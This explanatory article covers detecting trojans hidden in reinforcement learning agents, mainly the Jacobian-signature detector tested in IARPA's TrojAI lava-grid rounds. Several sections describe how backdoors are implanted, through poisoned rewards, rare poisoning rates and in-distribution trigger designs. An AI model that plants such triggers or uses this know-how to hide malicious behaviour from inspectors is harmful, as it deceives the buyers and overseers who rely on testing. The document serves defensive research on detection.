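# Universal trojan signatures in reinforcement learning agents

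## What is a trojaned reinforcement learning agent, and how were the test agents made?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that an attacker hides in a neural network during training. The network works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A trojaned reinforcement learning agent can steer a vehicle or play a game normally in every test its buyer runs, yet fail when the trigger appears.

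The buyer does not know the trigger, which makes such a trojan hard to find. In 2023 Manoj Acharya and colleagues at SRI International and Boston University proposed looking for a signature instead, meaning a property that differs between trojaned and clean agents and that an inspector can measure without knowing the trigger. Their signature is based on how an agent's outputs respond to small changes in ordinary observations, and they called it universal because it should hold across triggers and environments. They tested it on agents from a US government program, so interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how the program made those agents.

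### Learning to cross the lava

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes four environments in detail. The simplest of the agents moves around one of them, LavaWorld, which is a small square grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and a green goal square is in the bottom-right. A row or column of lava with a single gap separates them, and stepping into the lava ends the episode (one run of the task) in failure.

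At each step the agent chooses an action based only on its current observation, which covers the 7x7 block of squares in front of it, not the whole grid. For each square, three numbers represent its type, its color and the agent's own state, making 147 numbers in all. The policy is the neural network that turns these numbers into a score for each of the three possible actions: move forward, turn left and turn right.

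The reward is the number that training tries to make large. In LavaWorld an agent that reaches the goal at step t earns

R = 1 − 0.9 t/T,

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. With the limit of 250 steps that Ashcraft and colleagues used, arriving at step 25 earns 0.91 and arriving at step 200 earns 0.28. Everything else earns 0, including death in the lava. An ordinary agent thus learns to avoid lava only because lava ends its chance of reaching the goal.

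The agent also outputs a value estimate, a single number that predicts how much reward it will collect from its present situation onward. The estimate should be high when the goal is a few steps away and lower when the gap is still far off. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. For any observation, an inspector can therefore read three action scores and one value estimate from a finished LavaWorld agent.

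### Planting the trojan

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate a trojan in a deep reinforcement learning agent, meaning one whose policy is a neural network. They used six Atari games, with a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. An attacker can corrupt an image classifier by changing the labels on some training pictures, but reinforcement learning has no labels, so the attacker changes the rewards instead.

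In the targeted version of the attack, the agent got +1 for taking the attacker's chosen action while the patch was on the screen and −1 for taking any other. The penalty matters because if every action had earned +1, the value estimate for screens with the patch would have risen to match, and the chosen action would have looked no better than the rest. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the trojan. Without the patch, the trojaned agents played about as well as normal ones.

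The lava agents were made by applying the same idea to whole episodes. A single network trained on ten parallel copies of the environment. Eight were ordinary, and two had the trigger and a reward that favored the harmful act. The network learned two behaviors, and whether the trigger is present determines which one it uses.

### The TrojAI program

The agents come from TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The program was announced in 2019 and began a second phase in 2022, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It assumed that a customer obtains a trained model from outside, can see little or none of the training data, and must decide whether to trust the model.

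The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Its evaluation team and partners produced 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with trojans. Most of the models process images or text, and 1,912 are reinforcement learning agents. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the public record of the training set for the second of the two lava rounds, credits staff of NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

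Each reinforcement learning round had three sets of agents. NIST published the training set, with each agent labeled clean or trojaned, so that research teams could learn from it. It kept the test set on its own machines, where it ran each team's finished program without an internet connection. For each unseen agent, the program had to return the estimated probability that the agent contained a trojan. Teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours and gradually raise their scores by adjusting to the test set itself, so NIST kept a third, holdout set to detect this.

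### Two kinds of trigger

The first lava round opened in July 2023 and used LavaWorld as described above. Ordinary LavaWorld observations contain only whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ashcraft and colleagues gave each trojaned agent a trigger that either adds a fixed amount between 20 and 200 to every number in the observation or multiplies every number by a fixed factor between 10 and 24. If the trigger adds 100, a square with the code 2 reaches the network as 102. The harmful act is walking into the lava.

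The printed formula for the poisoned reward needs a correction. Both Reese and colleagues and Ashcraft and colleagues give it as 1 − R when the trigger is present and R is above zero, and as R otherwise. Because R is above zero only at the goal, this formula would give a triggered agent nothing for entering lava and would reward it most for reaching the goal as late as possible. The text of both works instead says that, with the trigger present, lava earns a positive reward and the goal earns 0. The measurements agree with the text. Ashcraft and colleagues counted a triggered episode as a success when the agent entered lava, and their trojaned agents succeeded in 98% of such episodes with an average reward of about 0.95. Under the printed formula, that average would have been close to zero.

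Without the trigger, the same trojaned agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of episodes, compared with 98% for the clean agents. A buyer who tested only ordinary behavior would have had no reason to suspect a trojan. These figures cover 238 agents, the same number as in one set from the first round, so they probably describe agents that the detection teams had to examine.

In the second lava round, from August 2023, the lava is scattered at random over an 11x11 grid instead of forming a line. There are ten lava squares, and a safe path is always left open. The trigger is a cross made of one lava square with four others directly above, below, left and right of it. Once an agent has seen the cross, it earns its reward by entering one of those five squares, and this change lasts until the episode ends. Because the task was hard, the builders started each agent on a smaller grid with five lava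 squares and no trigger, and added the cross only once the agent did well there.

The first round's trigger is out-of-distribution. No arrangement of lava and walls produces a square with the code 102, so an attacker would have to break into the system and alter the numbers as they pass from the sensor to the network. The cross is in-distribution, which means that random placement in the ordinary environment sometimes produces one. An attacker could also set one up without touching the agent's electronics, and Ashcraft and colleagues consider such triggers more dangerous for this reason. They note that a trigger that can occur by chance may also go off during the buyer's tests, but a five-square cross is rare enough to keep that risk low.

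In-distribution triggers can also be harder to teach. In a wider set of training runs that included other trigger patterns, Ashcraft and colleagues counted a trojan as learned when the agent responded correctly in 95% of triggered episodes. In LavaWorld, 242 of 450 attempts met this threshold. With randomly placed lava, only 99 of 741 did, although all 496 clean agents learned their task. NIST excluded agents that fell short of its accuracy criteria, so the detectors were tested on trojans that had been learned well. The rounds did not test whether a partly learned trojan would be as easy to detect.

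The second round also tested how well detectors worked with little training data. In its announcement, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, NIST told teams that they would at first receive one example agent, and more training agents once scores stopped improving. Starting with one example favored methods that carried over from the first round.

### Memory and continuous movement

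Two more rounds followed in the autumn of 2024. In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with a key or a ball, then walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end, where it can no longer see the first one. A network that processes each observation on its own cannot do this reliably, so the builders used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The walls take random colors in every episode, and the trojaned agent picks the wrong object when certain wall squares show a particular sequence of colors, which is the trigger. Early versions often did this when the colors only resembled the trigger, and the builders had to add ordinary episodes with near-miss patterns to correct this.

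Modified Safety Gymnasium replaces the grid with a simulated physical space. A three-wheeled car senses its surroundings by lidar and drives freely toward a green target while avoiding a red hazard, and teal cubes move around at random. When two of the cubes hold fixed positions relative to the car, for instance one on each side, the trojaned car heads for the hazard. This trigger can also occur naturally, at least briefly, yet 239 of 240 attempts to plant it succeeded. Being in-distribution therefore does not by itself explain why the cross trigger was so hard to teach.

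The agent counts below and the network designs for the lava rounds come from Reese and colleagues. Ashcraft and colleagues report the designs for the later two environments.

| Round | Agents (training / test / holdout) | Network designs | Trigger | Triggered behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lava round, July 2023 | 238 / 238 / 238 | 2 | Every number in the observation rescaled or shifted | Enters lava |
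| Second lava round, August 2023 | 222 / 296 / 296 | 2 | Cross of five lava squares | Enters the cross |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 / 48 / 48 | 2 (one design in two sizes) | Sequence of wall colors | Picks the wrong object |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 / 80 / 80 | 4 (two depths, two widths) | Two cubes in fixed positions around the car | Drives to the hazard |

### Scoring a detector

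NIST graded the detectors with two main measures. The first, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned agent a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two trojaned agents score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the trojaned agent scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

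Cross-entropy also depends on how confident the detector was. If the detector gives an agent the score p, the loss is −ln p when the agent is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean, and the final figure is the average loss over all agents. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.69. More confident mistakes produce larger losses. A score of 0.9 for a clean agent gives a loss of 2.3, while a score of 0.999 gives 6.9, though both wrongly classify the agent as trojaned. In a set of 238 agents, one error of the second kind adds about 0.03 to the average, which is noticeable when the detector is otherwise nearly perfect.

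TrojAI at first ranked the teams by cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues report that many early detectors were usually right but gave poor probabilities, and that teams spent much of their effort on calibration, or simply kept their scores away from 0 and 1 to avoid the worst penalties. The program eventually made AUC its primary measure. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a detector that gives 0.51 to every trojaned agent and 0.49 to every clean one has a perfect AUC of 1 but a cross-entropy of 0.67, barely better than guessing.

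## How does the detector work without looking for the trigger?

On ordinary grids, a trojaned lava agent moves like a clean one, so watching it play reveals almost nothing. But its action scores may react differently to small changes in its inputs. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for discrepancies in how a policy "evaluates state observations" when it chooses an action. Their detector measures how strongly each of the agent's outputs responds to each input, and a second neural network uses these measurements to estimate whether the agent contains a trojan. Reese and co-authors, who include five of the method's six developers, describe the steps.

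### From an agent to a list of numbers

The inspector first collects a set of clean observations, for instance by letting the agent run in the ordinary environment and saving the numbers it receives at each step. For each observation the inspector then computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives

J_ki = ∂y_k / ∂x_i,

where x_i is the i-th input and y_k the k-th output. If the entry for "move forward" and some input is −0.5, raising that input by 0.01 lowers the forward score by about 0.005. Standard software finds these derivatives by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to change the weights, except that here it runs all the way back to the inputs. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output.

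A lava agent has 147 inputs and four outputs (three action scores and the value estimate), so its Jacobian is a table with 147 × 4 = 588 entries for each observation. The method flattens this table into a single list by writing its rows one after another.

The inputs are codes rather than quantities. A square can't be a hundredth of the way from one object to the next, so the derivative describes a change that never happens in the game. The derivative still exists because the network multiplies and adds the codes like any other numbers.

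Reese and colleagues add a measure of how decided the agent is. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores s_a into action probabilities,

p_a = exp(s_a) / Σ_b exp(s_b),

and the entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a.

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of one action and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. Adding one entropy value per observation brings the list to 589 numbers.

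### Judging a whole set at once

One observation provides little information about an agent, so the classifier has to combine many of them, and their order should not affect the result. An ordinary network that took all the lists joined end to end would have to learn from examples that order doesn't matter. Ten observations can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and the training set for the first lava round had only 238 agents. The network would also have far too many inputs for so few examples, since 100 observations per agent would make 58,900 numbers.

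The detector avoids both problems with a design from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. Its output has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ),

where the sum runs over every x in the set X. A first network, φ, processes each observation's list separately and always with the same weights. The detector adds up the results, and a second network, ρ, turns the total into a verdict. Addition gives the same total in any order, so shuffling the observations cannot change the outcome.

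Suppose φ returned 1 for each observation in which no lava square lowered the forward score, and 0 otherwise. The sum would count those observations, and ρ could turn a high count into a high probability of a trojan. The real φ returns many numbers, and training determines what they measure.

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every order-independent function of a set can be written in this form if the elements come from a countable collection. For real-valued elements, like the entries of a Jacobian, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a later survey, states for that case that the form can approximate any continuous order-independent function as closely as desired. Neither result guarantees that training will find the right φ and ρ from a few hundred agents.

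An experiment in *Deep Sets* gives some reason for optimism. Networks learned to add up the digits in sets of at most ten, then had to do the same for sets of up to 100. On these larger sets, the summing design was much more accurate than recurrent networks of similar size, which read the digits one at a time.

The developers trained the detector on agents already known to be clean or trojaned. Each agent's whole set of lists, together with its label, forms one training example. Once trained, the detector needs only an unseen agent and some clean observations. It never receives a triggered observation, during training or afterward.

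### Why a trojan should leave a trace

According to Reese and colleagues, a trojaned agent misjudges the rewards or consequences of particular situations. If an agent's value estimate is high where an ordinary agent's would be low, such as when it is heading into lava, someone may have manipulated it. This reasoning doesn't depend on a particular trigger or environment, so they expect the signature to carry over to new ones.

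A figure in the paper illustrates this by comparing the attributions of a clean and a trojaned agent in the same situation. Attributions measure how much each part of the observation raises or lowers an action's score. In the clean agent, some parts lower the score for walking into the lava, but in the trojaned agent none do.

Without the trigger, the trojaned agents avoid lava about as reliably as clean ones, so it is not obvious how the detector can tell them apart. One possible explanation is that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An agent can avoid lava by lowering the score for moving forward or by raising the scores for turning, and the resulting probabilities can be identical. An agent can therefore lack negative attributions for one action and still behave normally.

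The same fact limits what the figure can prove. A clean agent could also have learned to raise the turning scores, and the figure shows only one agent of each kind. The detector has more information than a person looking at the figure, since it receives the derivatives of all the scores and learns from many agents which combinations distinguish trojaned agents from clean ones.

The explanation also doesn't fully match the measurement, because it concerns the level of the value estimate while the features record its slope. A distorted estimate will often have a distorted slope too, but an estimate that was too high by the same amount everywhere would have the same Jacobian as a correct one.

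### A toy example

A small invented agent shows another way in which a trojan could appear in the Jacobian. It is not taken from Acharya and colleagues. The agent has three inputs, each normally 0 or 1: g for a goal ahead, l for lava ahead and t for the trigger. It can step forward or turn, and the score for turning is always 0. The forward scores are

clean agent: 2g − 3l

trojaned agent: 2g − 3l + 6lt.

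The extra term matters only when lava and trigger are both present, and it then turns a score of −3 into +3.

| Observation | Chance of stepping forward, clean | Chance of stepping forward, trojaned | Derivative with respect to t, clean | Derivative with respect to t, trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava ahead, no trigger | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 6 |
| Goal ahead, no trigger | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
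| Lava ahead, trigger present | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0 | 6 |

Without the trigger, no behavioral test can tell the two agents apart, because their action probabilities are identical. Entropy depends only on those probabilities, so it is also identical (0.19 when lava is ahead) and can help the detector only where a trojaned agent's ordinary probabilities are slightly off. The derivative with respect to t, however, differs between the two agents even on a clean observation. The inspector does not have to know that t is the trigger, because the Jacobian covers every input and a classifier trained on labeled agents can learn which entries matter.

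The mechanism in the toy agents differs from the one that Reese and colleagues propose. With no trigger present, the derivative with respect to l is −3 in both agents, so the trojan does not distort the agent's response to ordinary consequences such as lava. It shows up as sensitivity to an input that should not matter. Both mechanisms could operate in a real agent, and a detector that receives the whole Jacobian can use either.

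An earlier SRI detector for image classifiers worked more like the toy mechanism. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each unit near the end of the network contributed to classes the network had not chosen. In trojaned classifiers, a few units that encoded the trigger contributed strongly to the attacker's class even on clean pictures. The detector then made these "ghost neurons" more active step by step. Accuracy fell quickly in a trojaned network and more gradually in a clean one, and a set-based network like the one above classified each one as trojaned or clean from the pattern of decline. The reinforcement learning method does not excite the units and passes the derivatives directly to the classifier.

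Sikka and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation for the pattern. If an attacker trains a trigger to work even when slightly altered, training weakens features whose contribution is too small to survive the alteration and concentrates the trigger's influence in a few strong ones. Their proof covers only the last-layer weights of a two-class classifier. It does not directly apply to the lava agents, because each agent in the first round learned one exact trigger.

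### Finding the trigger's inputs in a lava agent

No single number in a LavaWorld observation is reserved for the trigger, but some inputs may function almost like t. Ashcraft and colleagues describe one of the three numbers for each square as information about the agent's state. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, the library LavaWorld is built on, defines it as the state of a door, with 0 for open. LavaWorld has no doors, so if the agents used that encoding, 49 of their 147 inputs would be 0 in every ordinary observation.

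Training does not adjust a weight whose input is always 0, so in a clean agent these weights would stay near their random starting values. A trigger that adds 100 to every number makes those inputs nonzero, so training would adjust their weights. The derivatives with respect to those inputs could then differ between clean and trojaned agents, even on clean observations. This would not help detect triggers that multiply, since any multiple of 0 is still 0. This explanation is inferred from the encoding, and an inspector could test it by leaving those inputs out of the Jacobian and measuring how far accuracy falls.

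The second lava round is harder to explain in this way because its trigger, the lava cross, uses inputs that matter in ordinary play. If the toy agent's extra term were 6 times the product of five inputs, one for each square of the cross, its derivative with respect to any one input would be 0 unless the other four squares contained lava, which is rare on ordinary grids. The detector still did well in that round, which suggests that real networks do not implement the trigger as an exact product. A network that has learned to respond to five lava squares together probably responds a little to three or four, or its response to lava has changed more generally, as Reese and colleagues suppose.

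### The choice of observations

In the toy example, the difference between the agents disappears when l = 0. An inspector who sampled only open floor and goals would find two identical Jacobians, however many observations they took. Good samples include situations where the trojan could make a difference, which for the lava agents are those close to the lava. Reese and colleagues attribute the detector's best results to adequate sampling over extended episodes. They add that searching for the trigger could help by finding more situations in which an agent is near failure.

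Even with a well-chosen sample, the method is limited because first derivatives describe a network only very close to each observation. If the toy agent's extra term were 12l × max(0, t − 0.5), it would equal 6l when t is 1, so the trojan would work exactly as before. But when t is 0, a small increase in t would have no effect, so the derivative would be 0. Neural networks commonly contain units with thresholds like this.

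This matters for the first lava round, whose triggers push the codes far outside their ordinary range. A Jacobian computed at ordinary codes can reveal such a trojan only if learning the trojan also changed how the network responds to ordinary codes. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that change, so evidence for the signature has to come from tests with trained agents.

### What an inspector must have

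To use the method, an inspector must be able to compute derivatives through the agent's network, which normally means having the model file. The inspector also needs clean observations, from a simulator or recordings, and a collection of agents with known labels to train the classifier. This last requirement is probably the hardest to meet outside a research program, because somebody has to build trojaned agents similar enough to the one under inspection.

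The first requirement could be relaxed somewhat. An inspector who can only submit numbers and read the scores and the value estimate could approximate the derivatives by changing each of the 147 inputs slightly, one at a time, and recording the effect. That would take 148 runs per observation.

To check a LavaWorld agent, the detector performs four backward passes per observation and runs the classifier once. It does not run a separate search on each suspect agent. The inspector does not need the trigger, a guess about its form, the agent's training data or knowledge of what the attacker wanted the agent to do.

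### Why the signature is not "in the weights"

The detector measures the Jacobian, which depends on both the agent's weights and the observation. In the toy agent, for example, the derivative with respect to t is 6l, where 6 is a weight and l comes from the observation. The Jacobian would be the same for all observations only in a purely linear network, where every score is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. Descriptions of the method sometimes place the signature in the weights. In one sense every trojan is there, because the weights determine everything the network does, but the detector does not use the weights themselves as evidence.

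Reese and colleagues use the term weight analysis for methods that examine a model's parameters without running it on any input. The work of Acharya and colleagues fits neither this category nor trigger inversion well. Reese and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on trigger inversion but note that it does not explicitly invert a trigger.

The units inside a network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, rearranges the stored weights without changing the network's behavior. A method that analyzes the weights has to account for this, but the Jacobian stays the same because it depends only on how the network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs.

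The same property lets one classifier handle agents of different designs. Ashcraft and colleagues built some LavaWorld agents with three convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the grid, and others with a fully connected layer that takes in all 147 numbers at once. The two designs have weight tables of different shapes, but both produce a Jacobian with four rows and 147 columns. Changing the sensors or actions does change that shape. The car in Safety Gymnasium, for example, has lidar readings instead of grid squares and controls two wheels continuously, so a classifier built for 589 numbers per observation would have to be modified to process the car's Jacobian.

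## How accurate is it, and does it carry over to new environments?

Reese and colleagues report that the Jacobian detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first lava round and 0.98 on the second. The first score depends on adequate sampling over long episodes, but they don't specify how much sampling is adequate or give scores for shorter episodes. They also don't report how the detector performs without the entropy values or without the derivatives of the value estimate, so it is unclear which of the 589 numbers per observation matter most.

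The difference between the two scores is small. If half of the 238 test agents in the first round had trojans, there were 119 × 119 = 14,161 pairs of one trojaned and one clean agent, and an AUC of 0.99 means that the detector ranked about 140 of those pairs in the wrong order. With the same split among the 296 test agents in the second round, an AUC of 0.98 means about 440 wrong pairs out of 21,904. The standard error of each score is 0.007 to 0.008 by the usual approximation, so the detector's true AUC may be the same in both rounds or as much as 0.03 lower in the second.

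### What "without any tuning" could mean

Reese and colleagues write that the detector worked in the second round "without any tuning for the new environments". This could mean that SRI trained the classifier on first-round agents and applied it unchanged to the second round, in which case the signature itself carries over. It could also mean that SRI trained a new classifier on second-round agents, using the same design and settings. Then only the method carries over, and each classifier could have relied on clues specific to its own round.

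One such clue could be the derivatives with respect to the 49 door-state inputs, which the second round's lava cross doesn't change. A first-round classifier that depended on them would have done little better than chance on the new agents. A score of 0.98 would show that the classifier had learned something more general if it was carried over unchanged from the first round, but not if it was newly trained.

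The abstract's wording suggests that Acharya and colleagues used the classifier unchanged on the new agents. They write that detection works "even in transfer settings with novel RL environments and modified architectures", and transfer normally means training on one kind of case and testing on another. Agents in both lava rounds also receive observations of the same shape, so the old classifier could have processed the new agents' Jacobians without modification.

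The release schedule also suggests that the 0.98 is probably a transfer result, though this isn't certain. Reese and colleagues label the second dataset "rev1", and according to *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, NIST recorded which revision of the training data was available when a team submitted a detector. If rev1 was the initial release, it held only one example agent, which isn't enough to train a classifier to separate two groups. SRI would have had to reuse its classifier from the first round or build its own training agents. But rev1 could also be the first enlargement of that release, and neither the abstract nor Reese and colleagues make clear which it was.

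### How other detectors did in the second round

A score of 0.98 looks less remarkable beside the competition. TrojAI's evaluators compared 19 detectors from five teams that had passed a qualifying threshold in the second round. Reese and colleagues give these averages:

| Team | Detectors | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 5 | 0.999 | 0.128 |
| Perspecta | 6 | 0.999 | 0.448 |
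| SRI | 4 | 0.979 | 0.261 |
| SRI with Stony Brook University | 3 | 0.975 | 0.324 |
| PL-GIFT | 1 | 0.961 | 0.356 |
| All | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |

SRI's average nearly matches the score reported for the Jacobian method, but that may be a coincidence. SRI also developed other kinds of detector, and Reese and colleagues do not say which of its four entries used Jacobians. Two teams ranked the agents almost perfectly, so this round was too easy for 0.98 to stand out. The first round was no harder, since detectors that used only the weights also reached 0.99 there.

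The comparison could still be unfair to SRI. Teams that entered late had more second-round agents to train on, up to the full training set of 222. If the Jacobian classifier was trained on none of them, coming within 0.02 of the leaders would be impressive. Reese and colleagues call its generalization "state-of-the-art", but this can't be confirmed from the averages without knowing what each detector was trained on.

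The teams place in a different order on cross-entropy. A cross-entropy of L means that a detector typically gave the correct answer a probability of e^(−L). That probability is 0.88 for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, 0.77 for SRI and 0.64 for Perspecta, even though Perspecta's detectors ranked the agents almost perfectly. A buyer with a single agent to judge has no others to rank it against, and would get more usable probabilities from SRI's detectors than from Perspecta's.

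The evaluators also tried to learn which agents are hard to judge. They fitted decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to relate the detectors' accuracy to seven recorded properties of the agents and their training. The trees achieved an F1 score of 53%, which the evaluators considered too low to draw any conclusion from. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a model's positive predictions that are right and the share of actual positives that it finds. The evaluators observed elsewhere that rounds with few recorded properties tend to produce poor trees, and detectors this accurate also make few mistakes to explain. It is therefore still unknown what the missed agents in the second round have in common.

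### How far "universal" reaches

The evidence that the signatures are universal is strongest across types of trigger. A trigger that rescales every number in an observation has almost nothing in common with one that places five lava squares in a cross. If SRI applied its classifier unchanged, it detected trojans with a kind of trigger that was absent from its training data.

The map layout also changed, but this is a milder test because the agent still sees a block of the same size, and the same codes still stand for lava, walls and the goal.

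The networks differ mainly in size. Ashcraft and colleagues used a convolutional and a fully connected design for both environments. In the fully connected design, the layers that first process the observation grew from 100 and 64 units to 512 and 256. In the convolutional design, the layers that produce the action scores and the value estimate went from two layers of 64 units to one layer of 144. Acharya and colleagues presumably mean changes like these by "modified architectures". Carrying over to a new size is easier than carrying over to a new type of network, such as one with memory.

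The builders switched software libraries and added the easier starting grid, but they kept the same training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They also kept the same mixture of ordinary and triggered environments.

Other ways of training may matter more. *Angel or Demon*, a study of 14,664 combinations of attacks and training adjustments, found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) strengthened trojans in reinforcement learning agents by amplifying their gradients, while the other adjustments weakened the trojans. SAM steers training toward weights that can shift slightly without much loss of performance. The study did not test the Jacobian detector, and gradients with respect to weights differ from derivatives with respect to inputs. But an adjustment that strengthens or weakens a trojan could plausibly also change the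 trace it leaves in the Jacobian.

Both rounds used the same task and the same harm, walking into lava. A classifier trained on these agents could have learned only how trojaned agents react to lava, in which case it would score well in both rounds and fail wherever there is no lava. This is the weakest point in the case for universality. Reese and colleagues' explanation, that a trojaned agent misjudges the consequences of a situation, is broad enough to cover other harms, but the two lava rounds cannot test it.

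The two later TrojAI rounds, Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium, could have tested it, because neither involves lava. SRI entered both. One of its detectors scored an AUC of 0.955 on the 48 agents of Colorful Memory, and one scored 0.960 on the 80 agents of Safety Gymnasium. Reese and colleagues again do not identify the method behind each entry, so neither score can be attributed to Jacobians. With only 48 agents, the 0.955 score also has a margin of error of about 0.06.

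The method would need changes before it could run on these agents. In Colorful Memory, the trigger can be on the far wall, in the starting room or in both. When it is in the starting room, the agent sees it at the beginning and acts on it much later. A Jacobian that covers only the current observation would miss the effect of that earlier observation, so the inspector would have to extend the derivatives back to earlier observations or include the agent's memory among the inputs.

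Detectors in general seem to have been less accurate on the third of the agents with no trigger pattern on the far wall. The qualifying detectors were right 77% of the time on these agents, compared with 92% on the rest. Those detectors came from five teams and may have used quite different methods, so the gap can't be attributed to a weakness of Jacobians.

Safety Gymnasium agents steer continuously, so they have no set of three action scores from which to calculate the entropy. The builders also trained them with a different algorithm, OPAC2, which uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. The architecture affected detection within this one round, and the qualifying detectors were right about 95% of the time on the shallower networks and 84% on the deeper ones.

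The Jacobian method appears to have no published results on Atari games or robots. *TMT* (2026) uses a different method on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its detector monitors the policy's internal representations during operation for signs that a trigger has become active. The detector is trained only on runs without a trigger, and the problem as defined includes tasks it has never encountered. That is a stricter standard of transfer than a second lava grid, but the problem is also different, because the Jacobian method checks an agent before deployment.

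Experience from the rest of TrojAI is also reason for caution. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works well in one domain, such as image recognition, often fails in another, such as language, and that the teams needed significant work to adapt their methods each time. Moving from lava to a simulated car is a smaller change than moving from images to text, but larger than any for which the Jacobian method has a published score.

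### What an alarm would mean to a buyer

About half of the agents in the test sets had trojans. Among agents that a buyer might really acquire, the share is presumably much lower, and this greatly changes what an alarm is worth. If a share π of all agents is trojaned, and a detector catches a share s of those and raises a false alarm on a share f of the clean ones, then the share of its alarms that are right is

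πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 1% of agents are trojaned, and that the detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 95 of the 100 trojaned ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged agents, or about 16%, are trojaned.

These error rates are realistic for a detector with an AUC of 0.99. AUC alone does not determine them, but it does if the scores of trojaned and clean agents form two bell curves of equal width and the inspector sets the cutoff halfway between their peaks. On that assumption, small differences in AUC have large effects:

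| AUC | Trojaned agents caught | False alarms among clean agents | Alarms that are right if 1% are trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 93% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 1% | 41% |

The probabilities that a detector reports need the same correction. If they are accurate on a test set where half the agents are trojaned, a reported probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1% of agents are trojaned, the odds for the same result fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

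The detector is much more reliable when it passes an agent than when it flags one. In the example, it passes 9,410 of the 10,000 agents, and only five of those have a trojan. A buyer who accepts only agents that pass therefore cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. The detector also flags 495 sound agents, which the buyer must reject or pay to examine more closely. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) notes that the method detects trojaned agents but cannot remove the trojan.

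The inspector can also raise the cutoff. With the same two bell curves and an AUC of 0.99, if the cutoff allows only one false alarm per 1,000 clean agents, about 85% of alarms are correct, but the inspector misses 42% of the trojans.

A false-alarm rate that low is difficult to verify. The second round's test set held roughly 148 clean agents, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.7%. A detector whose real false-alarm rate was 2% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on all 148. In the 1% example, two out of three of that detector's alarms would be false, even if it caught 95% of trojans.

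## Do weight analysis and trigger search do as well?

The Jacobian detector needs ordinary observations and returns only a probability. Weight analysis needs no observations, and a successful trigger search returns the trigger itself. If either method were as accurate as the Jacobian detector on the same agents, a buyer would have little reason to compute Jacobians.

### A signature in the final layer

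Some trojan signatures lie in the weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examined the final layer of image classifiers, which turns a list of features h into one score per class. Each class k has its own row of weights, W_k. In trojaned classifiers, the row for the attacker's chosen class had unusually large positive weights.

The usual training rule explains why. One training image changes the row for class k by

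ΔW_k = η (y_k − p_k) h,

where η is the step size, p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. In most image classifiers the features in h can't be negative, so each image can only raise the weights in its labeled class's row and lower those in the others. The attacker labels triggered pictures of every kind as the target class, and that row rises on all of them.

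The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. For row sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12, Q is 8/10 = 0.8, and the class whose row adds up to 12 is suspect. On more than 700 TrojAI classifiers, Fields and colleagues caught 98% of the trojans triggered by a colored polygon, with 4% false alarms. Triggers made from photo filters were harder to detect, with 85% accuracy and 9% false alarms. The test doesn't need pictures or labeled example models.

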